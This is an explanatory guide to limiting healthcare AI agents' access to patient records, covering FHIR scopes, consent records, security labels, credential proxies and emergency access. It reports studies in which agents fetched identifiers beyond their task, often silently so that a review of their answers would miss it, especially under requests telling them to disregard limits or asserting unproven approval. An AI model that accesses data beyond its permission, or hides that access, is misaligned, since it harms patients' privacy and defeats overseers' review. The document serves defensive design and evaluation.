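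*Minimum Necessary Requirement*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that the rule does not cover disclosures to a health care provider for treatment, or a provider's requests for that purpose. The rule therefore doesn't limit what Mrs. Keller's clinic sends to the scanning clinic, although separate federal rules on addiction treatment records may. HHS's *FAQ 208* states that the rule does cover uses for treatment within the clinic, but that the clinic has substantial discretion. The clinic may set access by role and let those who treat patients open entire records. It doesn't have to review each use, but where a role needs the whole record, its policy must say so explicitly and justify it.

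HHS wrote the main guidance about people and last reviewed it in 2013. A clinic could perhaps defend a policy that gives a treatment agent whole records, but this would usually be unwise, because an agent can fetch five years of notes in seconds and keep them all in its working text, while a doctor with the same access reads only a few pages. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design proposal, warns that connectors to record systems typically grant broad access. It calls for limits before retrieval, because filtering is too late once the agent has the data.

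### Writing a narrow permission

Record systems that use FHIR can set such limits through SMART on FHIR, a standard way for programs to obtain permission. The program requests *scopes*, short strings that each describe a kind of access. An authorisation server decides which scopes to grant and issues an access token, a temporary pass that the program attaches to each request. The record system refuses any request that the token doesn't cover.

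HL7's *SMART App Launch* includes a scope for reading lab results. Without the web address that identifies its code list, it looks like this:

`patient/Observation.rs?category=laboratory`

- `patient/` restricts access to one patient, whom the system or user selects when the program starts.
- `Observation` covers vital signs and other measurements as well as lab results.
- `.rs` allows reading and searching. The other letters are `c` for create, `u` for update and `d` for delete.
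- `?category=laboratory` leaves out observations that are not lab results.

With this scope alone, the agent can check Mrs. Keller's potassium but can't open her notes, order a drug or look up her neighbour.

The `user/` prefix covers data that the current user may see, so it suits an agent that helps a nurse with many patients. The `system/` prefix is for software that runs with no user present, such as an overnight check for missing blood tests. Because no user's permissions limit that agent, its access depends on a policy the clinic has configured for it on the server. Neither SMART nor FHIR provides a way to describe these underlying permissions, so the same scope can give access to different records at two hospitals.

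Even the laboratory scope may be too wide. A urine drug screen from Mrs. Keller's addiction treatment is a lab result, so the agent could read it. According to HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, such a scope returns every matching record, even one that also belongs to other categories. The clinic might prefer to list the few kidney and potassium tests the agent needs, but HL7 still classes filtering by a defined set of codes as experimental. Scopes for writing are less specific. Permission to create blood pressure readings also allows a program to create any other observation, and permission to create medication orders covers both the renewal and the diuretic.

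The simpler wildcard scope `patient/*.rs` grants read access to every type of data the server offers now or adds later, so an agent that a clinic approved in 2026 could start reading genetic results in 2028 without new approval. The server may also grant different access from what the program requested. In one of HL7's examples, an app asks for a patient's allergies and receives read access to all her data. The clinic should compare the granted scopes with the registry entry and refuse any access beyond it.

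Limiting an agent's access to records can make its decisions less safe. A search can succeed but leave out records the agent isn't permitted to see. Suppose the clinic hides Mrs. Keller's addiction treatment from the agent, including her methadone, which interacts with several heart drugs. The agent checks her medication list, finds no interaction and proposes an order. It can't tell whether records were left out unless the clinic provides that information. It is safer to run the interaction check in separate software that has full access and returns only a warning that a clinician must review the order.

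Tokens should expire soon after the task ends. But a program can request `offline_access`, which gives it a second token to get new access tokens after the user is no longer online. Mrs. Keller's agent doesn't need this to fetch one result for a nurse, but an agent that waits days for a scanning clinic to reply might. In that case, its owner should explicitly approve the longer access.

Permission across organisations is less settled. *SMART Permission Tickets*, an unofficial draft, describes a signed grant that a program could present to several record holders and exchange at each one for a local token, so the patient would authorise access once. In *Proposal 001*, Mandel (2026) suggests a fallback for record holders that need to deal with the patient directly before issuing a token.

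### Agents that fetch more than they need

These limits matter partly because agents can request more data than a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 invented cases in healthcare and 15 other fields. Nobody tried to trick the agents, and every task could be completed without accessing unneeded data. In one healthcare case, an agent that needed two blood sugar values could request just those two fields or the complete record, which also contained a national identity number and home address.

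All ten models sometimes fetched sensitive data that the task did not need. The rate ranged from 7% of cases for a small Llama model to 52% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models that completed more tasks also tended to fetch unneeded data more often (the rank correlation was 0.82), so a low rate may only mean that a model completes few tasks. A privacy instruction reduced the excess access, but by less than half for all five models that received it. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 21% to 12%.

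Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting the data before it reaches the agent, for example with tools that return only certain fields. The workflow's owner should choose those fields with a privacy reviewer or clinical expert, rather than leaving the choice to the agent.

#### The silent access study

Medical agents that fetch identifiers unnecessarily often leave no sign of it in their answers. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, measured how often this happens. They generated records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced names, birth dates, social security numbers and other identifiers with invented markers. An agent could call one tool for clinical information, one for lab results and one for ten identifiers. If a marker appeared in the final answer, the agent must have called the identifier tool.

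Lee and colleagues gave the agents nine tasks. Five, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while the other four did, for instance to verify a patient's date of birth. They combined the tasks with four levels of instruction, from loosest to strictest: to gather everything the agent could, no privacy instruction, to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, and a formal policy modelled on the minimum necessary rule. They also varied the request, from plain versions to ones that claimed authority or urgency, told the agent to disregard its limits, or asserted that someone had already approved the access.

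Each run had 22,000 trials. Three models were tested in five runs each, with different wording, and two models in one run each, for a total of 17 runs and 374,000 trials. The calls were made in May and June 2026, and newer models have since appeared.

For the tasks that needed no identifiers, let *N* be the number of trials, *s* the number in which the agent called the identifier tool but no marker appeared in the answer, and *d* the number in which a marker did appear. Then:

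- unnecessary access rate = (*s* + *d*) / *N*
- silent access rate = *s* / *N*
- share of unnecessary access that a check of the answers would miss = *s* / (*s* + *d*)

Without the instruction to gather everything, DeepSeek V4 Pro had an unnecessary access rate of 24.4% and a silent access rate of 10.4%, so a reviewer who read only its answers would have missed about 43% of the unnecessary access. The rates were 18.8% and 9.8% for Qwen3.6-Plus, and 10.5% and 5.5% for GPT-OSS-120b. The reviewer would have missed about half of the unnecessary access by each of these two models.

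Across these three models, stricter instructions reduced unnecessary access from 14–97% under the loosest instruction to 1.3–6.7% under the strictest, and silent access from 6–29% to 1.1–6.2%. The remaining silent access all came from requests that tried to override the agent's limits or claimed prior approval.

The averages overstate how often this would happen on an ordinary day, because six of the seven kinds of request put some pressure on the agent. The three models called the identifier tool unnecessarily in only about 1% of trials when given a plain request and no instruction to gather everything. When the request contained an unproven claim of approval, they did so in 43% to 76% of trials. An agent can't verify such a claim by reading it, so the clinic should have its approval software send approvals directly to the gate and should not accept a statement in the conversation as approval.

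Even the plain-request figure may be too low for other systems. The identifier tool's description marked it as restricted at every instruction level, and many real tools have no such warning. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found so much excess access without any manipulation, though they also used older models and different tasks.

Of the other two models, GPT-5.5 made almost no unnecessary calls unless the instruction told it to gather everything, and Claude Opus 4.8 made none at all. But when told to access identifiers only when strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the identifier lookups its tasks required. In a clinic, skipping a birth date check could put a result in the wrong patient's record. A test of access limits has to count missed lookups as well as unnecessary ones, since otherwise an agent that opens nothing would get a perfect score. Each of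 these two models had only one run, and reasoning settings differed across the five models tested, so the results are a poor basis for ranking products.

Unneeded identifiers did not clearly improve the answers, and a patient's passport number, for example, is unlikely to help anyone stage her kidney disease. A small benefit remains possible because the two AI raters that scored the answers for completeness had only fair agreement.

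#### Three gates and why they did so well

Lee and colleagues then placed a gate in front of the identifier tool. They tested three gates on the same 5,188 calls, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. None of the gates received the patient's identifiers.

| Gate | Unneeded calls it allowed (of 1,356) | Needed calls it blocked (of 3,832) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro judges its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
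| Claude Opus 4.8 judges them | 0% | 0.574% |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

Without a gate, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the trials that needed no identifiers. The first gate reduced this to about 0.02% and the other two eliminated it. The separate model made fewer errors of both kinds than the model that judged its own calls, which supports having something other than the agent decide.

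Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these error rates are a best case. They labelled the tasks using a rule under which identifiers are necessary only for purposes such as verifying identity, contacting the patient, checking insurance or matching records. They then gave the two model-based gates the same rule that determined the correct answers. The fixed-rule gate looked up the labels themselves, so it could not make an error by this measure.

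A clinic has no such labels, so someone there must write the rule, and real tasks will not always fit it. Booking Mrs. Keller's scan may require her birth date, so that the scanning clinic can match her record, but not her social security number. The study's tool returned both in one call, so a gate that correctly allowed the call would still release nine identifiers the booking did not need. The researchers assigned the labels without a clinician's review. They also tested needed calls with only two kinds of request, and did not examine what an agent does after a refusal, such as trying again or looking for another route.

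The fixed rule still suggests a strong, easy-to-implement safeguard for tasks whose type the clinic knows in advance. An agent that only stages kidney disease should not have an identifier tool. If an agent does need identifiers, separate tools for birth date, phone number and insurance number would be safer than one that returns everything. Lee and colleagues also want staff to be able to override a refusal, with each override logged, since people who are blocked by mistake may otherwise work around the system.

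Removing identifiers from tool results is harder with real notes than it was in the study, which kept clinical data and identifiers in separate tools. A cardiology letter usually contains the patient's name and may mention her daughter's phone number.

The law does not require a test of necessity for each call, and Lee and colleagues present their test as a stricter rule that an institution may impose on its agents. Silent access in this study therefore does not measure legal violations or harm to patients.

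### Keeping keys away from the agent

Limiting an agent's access achieves little if the agent can find the password to a broader account. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes this problem among nine agents in routine use at a healthcare technology company. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 keys to outside services in one agent's startup file, where the agent could read them. On two machines, any program could read the file that stored an agent's credentials, and on another machine a key to the AI model service was exposed. These were the audit's four high-severity findings, and the team fixed all of them the same day.

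One of the four layers in Maiti's design is a *credential proxy*, a small program that runs beside the agent and holds its keys. The agent sends its request without a key. The proxy checks the destination, size and rate of requests, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the reply. An attacker who takes control of the agent can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, but can still send requests through the proxy, so the key should have narrow permissions.

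Another layer restricts outbound connections. Each agent has a list of permitted destinations, and the network blocks and logs attempts to reach any others. Mrs. Keller's agent could reach the record system, the model provider and the scanning clinic, but not an unknown website, even if instructions in a malicious document directed it there. The list needs upkeep because services change their network addresses. It restricts where an agent can send data, but not which data it sends. Maiti's list for operations agents includes the messaging services Slack and Telegram, so an agent could send patient data to either without breaking the rule.

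The remaining layers are a sandbox, which isolates the agent's programs from the rest of the machine, and labels that mark who sent a message and which text the agent should not trust. Maiti considers the labels the weakest layer because they depend on the model following instructions, while the others work regardless of what the model does. The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is negligible compared with the half a second or more the model takes to respond.

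Maiti describes the team's progress as 90 days of hardening, although its dated steps run only from 3 February to 11 March.

| Control | 3 February | 16 February | 9 March | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | In startup files | In a locked file | In a locked file | In a credential proxy |
| Outbound connections | Unrestricted | Unrestricted | Filtered by domain name | Permitted list for each agent |
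| Isolation | None | None | Separate user accounts | Sandbox |
| Message labels and rules | None | None | Written rules | Full set |

The dated columns describe templates for new machines. The audit found keys in startup files two days after the third template appeared, so the better templates had evidently not protected every machine. Six of the nine machines had no finding above low severity. Two of the other three still had open medium-severity findings, mostly about settings files spread across the agents' working folders.

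This is useful evidence that exposed keys occur in a real company and that a routine scan can find them, but much weaker evidence that the four layers work. The measures in the last column were still a migration target when Maiti wrote, so the results come mainly from simpler measures such as firewalls and file permissions. There was no comparison group. "Clean" means that the scan found nothing serious, and Maiti does not report testing the defences by attacking the machines. Maiti, an executive at the healthcare technology company Commure who also runs a security firm, is reporting on his own team's work. The permitted destinations suggest that the agents did software development, operations and security work, which is very different from renewing prescriptions.

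Maiti compares the design with 11 case studies from an earlier experiment in which researchers attacked agents built on the same software, and matches each case to a layer that should stop it. Nobody reran the attacks against the finished design. Maiti claims in the abstract that the design covers all 11 cases, but in the body that it directly mitigates nine. One of those nine needed no defence because it involved agents helping each other, so the count should be eight.

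The scanner was an AI agent that could log in to all nine machines, which made it the most valuable target in the fleet. Maiti's team limited its account and stored its activity log where the agent could not alter it. He suggests future designs could use an ordinary scanner or separate permission to find problems from permission to fix them. For a small clinic, the ordinary scanner seems the better choice, because searching files for exposed keys doesn't require a language model.

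### Withdrawing access

An agent needs to lose its access when its project ends, its owner leaves without a successor or its task changes. The expiry date in the registry makes this the default, so someone has to act to keep an agent running. Without such a date, access can long outlast its purpose, as happened with the departed physician's calendar in Ontario.

Disabling an agent's account may not end its access. Suppose the clinic retires Mrs. Keller's agent at noon, and its access tokens last ten minutes. A record server that checks only a token's expiry time will accept the last one until 12:10. If the agent has a token for offline access and the clinic forgets to cancel it, the agent may obtain new access tokens all afternoon. The clinic also has to remove scheduled jobs, calendar invitations, the keys held by the proxy and any access that the scanning clinic granted.

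Prakash and colleagues would also freeze the agent's memory at retirement and keep a record of the shutdown. Patient data in that memory still needs an owner and a deletion date. Someone should try the old credentials on every system in the registry entry, including those outside the clinic, to confirm that they no longer work.

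## Recording patient consent so that software can check it

The limits on an agent's account reflect what the clinic allows, but Mrs. Keller's refusal to share her addiction notes is her own decision. The gate can enforce it only if someone has recorded it in a form that software can compare with a tool call. The clinic first has to know which kind of consent it is recording, because health services use the word for at least three different agreements.

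### Three kinds of consent

| Consent to | What Mrs. Keller decides | Where a clinic can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Whether to have the scan or take a higher dose | A signed form or a doctor's note |
| Data use | Who may see or receive which records, and why | A consent record |
| AI involvement | Whether an agent may handle her care or her records | No standard place |

She can give any one of these without the others. If she tells the agent to go ahead with the scan, she has agreed to a procedure, and the agent should not treat that as permission to send five years of notes. Permission to share her kidney results with a specialist does not authorise a higher diuretic dose.

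Software handles consent to data use better than other kinds of consent. HL7 intends Consent, the FHIR format for consent records, to serve several purposes but has fully modelled only privacy. Consent to treatment therefore tends to stay in a form or a note, so an agent that prepares a treatment needs a clinician to confirm that the patient agreed to it.

The format has no dedicated field for consent to AI involvement, but a rule can name a device as well as a person or an organisation, so the clinic could record that Mrs. Keller does not want "heart-agent-2" to handle her records. If the clinic later replaced that agent with heart-agent-3, her refusal would not apply to the new agent, so the rule should name a group that contains every agent the clinic runs. Some laws require notice instead of consent, and reading a notice does not count as agreeing to AI involvement. Since January 2025,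 California has required clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their clinical information, unless a licensed provider reviewed it.

### When sharing data needs consent

In the United States, HIPAA generally lets providers share health information for treatment, payment and running their services without separate written consent, according to National Law Review. Mrs. Keller may ask her clinic to restrict a disclosure. The clinic usually doesn't have to agree, but if it does, it must honor the restriction except in some emergencies. Her consent record should therefore show whether the clinic agreed to her request or only recorded it.

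Stricter rules, known as 42 CFR Part 2, cover patient records from addiction programmes that the federal government runs, regulates or assists. Sharing these records generally requires the patient's consent. HHS revised the rules in 2024 and gave organisations until 16 February 2026 to comply. On that date its civil rights office began accepting complaints and breach reports, according to Healthcare Innovation's *HHS Announces Civil Enforcement Program for Substance Use Disorder Records*.

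One consent can now cover all future sharing for treatment, payment and operations. According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the consent form must state the programme that discloses the records, the intended recipients, the scope, the purpose and the expiry, and must warn that recipients may pass the records on under HIPAA. Apart from the warning, these items are close to the fields of a machine-readable consent record, so a clinic could fill in the form and the record at the same time.

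Several details in the HHS summary of the revised rules affect how a clinic sets up an agent:

- A health service that receives records under the broad consent may pass them on as HIPAA allows. If Mrs. Keller signed one at her addiction clinic two years ago, the law may permit her heart clinic to send the notes she now wants withheld. A gate that checked only legality would let them through.
- Each disclosure made with consent must include a copy of the consent or a clear explanation of its scope. The agent's sending tool should attach this automatically.
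- A counsellor's separately kept notes on what a patient said in sessions need their own consent, which the broad one does not supply.
- Nobody has to store addiction records separately. Software can't assume that a document is safe to send because of the folder it came from.

Some state laws are also stricter than HIPAA, such as those on HIV status or adolescent health. A note by Mrs. Keller's cardiologist that mentions methadone may fall outside all of these laws because a heart clinic is not usually an addiction programme, though she would probably mind its disclosure as much as that of a protected record.

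In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using health data, plus a further condition because the data are sensitive. Consent is one option, but health services generally rely on others, such as the provision of care. The newer *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which creates the European Health Data Space, takes the same approach. It treats the services through which professionals access records as a public task and gives patients ways to refuse.

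Under this regulation, patients may hide all or part of their records from health professionals, after being warned that this could affect their care. Professionals may still see hidden data when a patient's vital interests require it, and the patient must be able to find a clear log of that access. Each country may let people opt out of the access services entirely, with or without an emergency exception. The regulation has been in force since March 2025, but its general provisions apply only from 26 March 2027, and some obligations do not apply until 2029 or 2031, according to BDO's *European Health Data Space Regulation (EHDS)* (2025).

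Healthcare providers must not be able to see that a patient has restricted access to any information. This will be awkward for agents, because a warning from a separate drug-interaction check may reveal to the doctor that a hidden drug exists. European clinics will need national rules on when such a warning is acceptable.

### Writing the record

A short record can hold Mrs. Keller's wishes. The one below simplifies the current FHIR format, Release 5, which HL7 still classifies as for trial use.

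```
status:      active
subject:     Mrs. Keller
period:      1 December 2026 to 30 November 2027
controller:  her heart clinic
decision:    deny
provision 1  (an exception, so it permits)
    actor:     the scanning clinic, as recipient
    action:    disclose
    purpose:   treatment
    provision 1.1  (an exception to 1, so it denies)
        securityLabel:  substance use
```

The controller is the organisation that must enforce the record. The first decision is the default, and each provision below it is an exception that reverses the level above. A request matches a provision only if it meets every condition in that provision. Software starts from the default, reverses the answer at each level that matches, and stops when no further level matches. Moehrke's *Consent with Segmented data* gives a sample record with the same alternating structure.

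The default matters most for requests that nobody anticipated. If the default is "deny", a pharmacy that Mrs. Keller never mentioned gets nothing under this record. If it is "permit", with a single exception for addiction notes, the pharmacy gets everything else. But a default of "deny" could stop her own clinic's doctors from opening her file, so the clinic in this example applies the record only to outside disclosures.

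Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In an HL7 example, one organisation may see a patient's data for three years, but not for payment, except for claims, claim responses and accounts. Some codes are also ranked by strictness. A rule that denies access to "restricted" data also denies access to "very restricted" data, and a rule that permits access to "very restricted" data also permits access to "restricted" data.

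Two systems that both support FHIR Consent may still be unable to exchange this record. HL7's *Scalable Consent Management*, a draft US profile, allows only one level of nested exceptions, which is enough for Mrs. Keller's record but not for the payment example. HL7's *Da Vinci Health Record Exchange (HRex)* prohibits limits based on security labels, so it cannot express her exception. A clinic should test the actual exception with each partner, because a partner that drops provision 1.1 would treat the record as permission to share everything.

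The format does not define how to enforce a record. It also allows a clinic to store only a scanned form with a date and a status. An agent can find such a record and see that it is "active" without learning that the form contains a refusal. The gate should treat a record without computable rules as missing information and refer the request to a person.

### Labels on the data

Provision 1.1 works only if software can recognise an addiction note. FHIR marks such notes with security labels, which are codes attached to a document or data entry. One label can give the subject, such as substance use, and another the level of confidentiality.

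A labelling service usually adds them. The version that SHIFT-Task-Force's *Security Labeling Services (SLS)* describes inspects conditions, observations and medication entries, compares their codes with lists of sensitive codes, and writes the matching labels onto the entries. It can also record that 42 CFR Part 2 is the legal basis. The blog post *Segmenting sensitive health topics* (2019) sets out where this fits in a request:

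1. A program asks for data and supplies its identity, its user's identity and role, and its purpose.
2. The access software decides whether this requester may have anything at all, and within what limits.
3. The record server fetches the data.
4. The labelling service examines the data and adds labels.
5. The access software compares the labels with the limits and removes what the requester may not have.
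6. The server returns the rest.

With an agent, steps 4 and 5 must happen before the result reaches the model. They must happen again when the agent sends something out, because the recipient may not be entitled to everything the agent is allowed to read.

Free text is harder to label than codes. HL7's *FHIR Data Segmentation for Privacy* states that labels should reflect both the wording of notes and what a reader could infer from them. Its example is an appointment at a clinic known for addiction treatment, which reveals the diagnosis without mentioning it. An agent that books visits routinely creates and reads such entries.

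Agents also write new text, which may have no labels. If Mrs. Keller's agent reads her addiction notes and then drafts a summary, the unlabelled summary could contain her diagnosis. One cautious rule would give each new document the strictest label of anything the agent read during the task. However, a harmless booking letter may then become restricted because the agent opened an addiction note earlier in the task. Labelling the finished text by its own content would restrict fewer documents but miss more sensitive information.

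Sensitivity labels also need protection because, as HL7 warns in the same guide, they can reveal the information they are meant to protect. If a set of documents were marked "substance use entries removed", the scanning clinic would learn roughly what Mrs. Keller wanted to keep from it.

US rules give clinics little assurance that their software supports any of this. ONC, the government office that certifies record systems, earlier declined to adopt a proposal on patient-requested restrictions (McDermott+, *ONC Final Rule Adopts New Health IT Certification Requirements*). It did add a technical requirement to support a patient's right to request a restriction, according to *SDOH Data as Health Care Data*. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule* (2026) then proposed removing the certification criterion for sending security tags. The final rule cut 14 criteria and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts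 health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). A buyer should ask the vendor to demonstrate labelling on a test patient rather than rely on a certificate.

### Three requests

Suppose the agent proposes to send the scanning clinic three sets of documents, each for treatment.

| Request | Matches provision 1? | Matches provision 1.1? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last scan report and potassium results | Yes | No | Permit |
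| Letter from her addiction counsellor, labelled "substance use" | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Current medication list, including methadone, with no label | Yes | No | Permit |

Even when the software handles the third request exactly as the record specifies, the methadone on the list can still reveal Mrs. Keller's secret. Doctors also prescribe methadone for pain, so the list does not prove that she was treated for addiction, but many clinicians would guess that she was. The European regulation describes the same problem with medication that could reveal other sensitive issues.

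The *SHIFT SLS ValueSets Implementation Guide* includes an example code list for substance use that covers medications and observations as well as conditions, because any of them can indicate the diagnosis. With this list, the labelling service would mark the methadone entry, and the access software would remove it.

Then the scanning clinic would receive a medication list that looks complete but omits a drug that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Whether this is safer depends on what the clinic does with the list. If it only performs an ultrasound, it may not need the list, and the agent should leave it out. If it might give her a drug, someone should explain the risk to Mrs. Keller and ask whether she would share the methadone entry while still withholding the notes. She refused to share "addiction notes", but nobody asked about her prescriptions, so the form that creates the record should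 ask about both.

### Rules that contradict each other

Mrs. Keller has one consent rule, but a patient with several illnesses may set dozens over ten years, through different forms and portals, and some of them will conflict. Muslim and Grégoire (2026), in *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework*, trace the problem to the timing of conflict checks. Many consent systems use XACML, a standard for access rules under which software compares the rules only when somebody requests a record. If one rule permits access and another denies it, the system settles that request by applying a general principle such as "denials win", but both rules stay in place and the patient never learns that they conflict.

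A rule can also fail without contradicting anything. In an example from Muslim and Grégoire, a patient tries to block outside specialists by naming a department, but the software does not match that attribute as she expects, so the specialists keep their access.

Their framework, published in March 2026, checks each rule before it takes effect. A rule has the form *C* = ⟨grantee, target, effect⟩, where the grantee is a health professional, the target is one record or a whole episode of care, and the effect is permit or deny. A new rule starts as a draft. A checking module refuses to activate it in either of two cases:

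- It denies access to the professional who created the record. The framework guarantees that authors and patients can always see their own records.
- An active rule has the same grantee and the same target but the opposite effect.

An active rule stays in force until it expires or the patient revokes it. When a professional requests a record, the software first checks the guarantee for authors and patients. If that does not decide the request, the software searches for an active rule that permits the professional to see the record at that time.

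This design would not always enforce Mrs. Keller's refusals. Suppose she permits a cardiologist to see everything from her hospital stay in March, then denies him one addiction note from that stay. The two rules have different targets, an episode and a single record, so the module detects no conflict and activates both. When the cardiologist requests the note, the software checks only for a permission that covers it. It finds the one for the hospital stay and opens the note, even though her refusal is still active.

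The module should compare overlapping targets as well as identical ones, and when a request arrives, the narrower rule should take precedence, as it does with nested exceptions in FHIR. If a patient permits a doctor to see a record and later denies access, the framework as written treats the denial as a conflict and does not activate it, so the doctor keeps access until the patient revokes the earlier permission. A safer system would block access immediately and then ask the patient which rule they meant.

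Muslim and Grégoire suggest that a language model could turn a patient's own words into draft rules for the module to check. This could help people who find consent forms hard to use. The module would not catch a rule that is consistent but wrong, such as one that names the wrong clinic, so someone still has to read the finished rule back to the patient.

Tests of the framework used simulations with synthetic data on a single computer. With 25,000 new rules, a fifth of them contradictory or redundant, checking took an average of 1.62 milliseconds per rule. With 100,000 rules, the average was 7.69 milliseconds. For access requests against 10,000 rules, the framework took 4.2 to 6.3 milliseconds, compared with 7.0 to 7.8 for standard XACML, and the gap widened with more rules.

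These results show that early checking is fast enough to be practical. The time saved hardly matters for an agent, because its model is far slower than either system. The tests measured speed, so the problem with overlapping targets could not have shown up in them, and no patient wrote a rule or judged whether the software had interpreted it correctly. The grantees were all health professionals. A clinic that adapted the framework for agents would have to add agents as a separate kind of grantee, or check both the agent and the person it acts for.

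### Emergency access

If Mrs. Keller arrives at a hospital unconscious, nobody can ask her to lift a restriction on her records. Record systems therefore often have a "break-the-glass" function, which lets a clinician override normal limits and logs the override. Commonly, the clinician types a reason and the whole file opens.

Muslim and Grégoire propose a narrower method. The clinician logs in, confirms the patient's identity with a biometric reading such as a fingerprint, and connects devices that measure vital signs. Software uses fixed criteria to infer which emergencies are present, such as a lack of oxygen, and a table lists the kinds of past care relevant to each. An outside authority then issues a signed token that specifies the clinician, the patient, the permitted kinds of care and a time limit. The record system releases only the episodes with a matching tag and logs the use of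 the token. Access doesn't depend on the patient's consent rules, so an old refusal can't block urgent care.

In simulations of six emergencies, the system released from 7% of a 500-item record for low blood sugar to 22% for trauma. With a 1,000-item record, the range was 4.5% to 14.6%. Muslim and Grégoire conclude that the method keeps essential information, but they measured only how much it withheld, so a system that released nothing would score best. To test their conclusion, researchers would need to ask emergency doctors which items they needed and count how many of those the system left out.

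If Mrs. Keller is barely breathing after taking too much methadone, the most useful part of her record is her addiction treatment. The system would release it only if someone had linked low oxygen to addiction care in the table and tagged those episodes correctly. Some emergencies, such as a psychiatric crisis, may not show up in vital signs. A clinic that adopted this design would still need a way for a doctor to open more of the record and explain why.

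The framework logs every override but does not specify who reviews the log. A clinic should name a reviewer, set a deadline of a few days, and have the reviewer check whether the emergency was real and whether the clinician accessed more data than it required. The patient should also be able to see the log entry. Without this review, staff may learn to use the override as the quickest way around inconvenient restrictions.

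An agent should not be able to break the glass by itself, because a false claim of an emergency could mislead it, just as false claims of approval did in the tests by Lee and colleagues. The framework lets only health professionals make emergency requests, and clinics should keep that restriction. Where the law allows, the agent can tell a clinician that restricted records may exist and let the clinician decide whether to break the glass.

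### Consent systems in use

England has one of the largest consent systems with published figures, though it covers a different choice from Mrs. Keller's. Its National Data Opt-Out lets people refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning, but not for their own care. The health service lists each choice by NHS number, and organisations check their data against the list before using it. In November 2024 the list held 3,619,104 opt-outs, or 5.40% of people registered with a family doctor, according to the NHS's *National Data Opt-Out*.

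Many people seem not to know what they have chosen. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that, in a survey of 1,279 UK adults in May 2026, 27% thought they had opted out and another 36% did not know that they could. The official opt-out rate at the end of that month was 5.62%. If the survey is representative, roughly four in five of those who thought they had opted out were mistaken. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered the whole UK and some respondents may have had a different opt-out in mind, such as the separate one that English family doctors hold. A deliberation described in NHS England's *Cohort 3 the opt out landscape and patient choice* started from the view that the current choices are complex and can be confusing.

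A database can record patients' choices accurately and still misstate what they want. An agent that finds no refusal on file can conclude only that nobody recorded one. It is worth showing patients the choices the system will act on before it first discloses their sensitive records.

An opt-out is also a poor guide to a person's other views. In the same survey, 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data reported that they had opted out. Opt-outs in England rose in 2021 in response to government plans for a central database of family doctors' records, as Strongman describes. Only 35% of respondents in the 2026 survey supported doctors and nurses using AI tools, but a clinic still has to ask a patient separately whether she objects to an agent booking her scan, and should not infer this from a research opt-out.

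In India's national digital health programme, requests for patient data go to a consent manager that is separate from the hospital holding the data. The consent manager asks the patient and, if the patient agrees, issues a signed, machine-readable permission that states the purpose, the types of data, the dates covered and an expiry. This suits an agent's requests because each permission is specific and software can verify it. The number of permissions issued would be a weak measure of success, because it includes approvals from patients who didn't read the requests.

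*Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* reports that separating sensitive data within a record has remained technically possible in the United States but has received little support. The pilot most relevant to Mrs. Keller is *FHIR Granular Sensitive Data Segmentation* (2025). Its team built a web portal where patients could choose not to share substance use records, and an engine that labels and removes those records using FHIR Consent. They tested it on real patients' records. Physicians helped design the engine. It assigns each item a confidence score for being sensitive, and the health service sets the cut-off.

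The cut-off makes explicit how readily the engine withholds information, a choice that a simple code list hides. If the engine rated methadone 0.7 for substance use, it would share it at a cut-off of 0.8 and withhold it at 0.5. A lower cut-off protects more sensitive information but also removes more that a doctor might need. The pilot shows that the parts can work together on real records, which a simulation cannot show, but it does not show that the engine is accurate. Doctors may also disagree about what belongs in a category. *Physicians’ Perspectives on HL7 Information Policy Sensitive Value Set* compares HL7's categories with physicians' own.

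German university hospitals have used FHIR Consent to exchange research consents between sites. *A FHIR has been lit on gICS* reports that implementing it correctly remains a challenge and takes extensive practical experience. A small clinic will probably need help with it.

None of these programmes was built around agents, so their evidence is about the records an agent would rely on. The most important number for Mrs. Keller's clinic is the share of sensitive documents that its software labels correctly, and the clinic will have to measure this itself. Two clinicians could read a sample of several hundred documents, agree on which ones reveal addiction treatment, and compare their list with the software's labels. They should count the sensitive documents that the software missed separately from the harmless ones it labelled as sensitive.

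Even a good result may protect individual patients poorly. If the software catches 95% of sensitive documents and Mrs. Keller has 40 of them, it will miss two on average. The chance that it catches all 40 is only about 13% (0.95⁴⁰), assuming the misses are independent. At 99% the chance is about 67%. The nurse who approves the first disclosure to a new clinic should therefore read the documents for sensitive information the software missed, and her approval screen should list this check as part of her job.

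## Asking patients during a task and staying within what they agreed

Mrs. Keller's consent record covers one scanning clinic and one refusal, but it can't list in advance everyone the agent will deal with. If the clinic has no free slots, the agent tries a second one. That clinic asks for her insurance number, and her insurer asks for a letter from her cardiologist. Each exchange gives information about her to someone she never named. Someone has to ask her during the task, and software has to make the agent follow her answer.

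### Telling the patient that an AI is acting

Mrs. Keller's "yes" means little if she thinks she is texting a nurse. The agent should tell her in its first message that it is an AI, which clinic it works for, what it is trying to arrange and how to reach a person. She also needs a way to get the scan without using the agent, because otherwise telling her about it gives her no real choice.

From August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted, requires the makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to design those systems so that people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. These people include the receptionist whom the agent phones at the scanning clinic.

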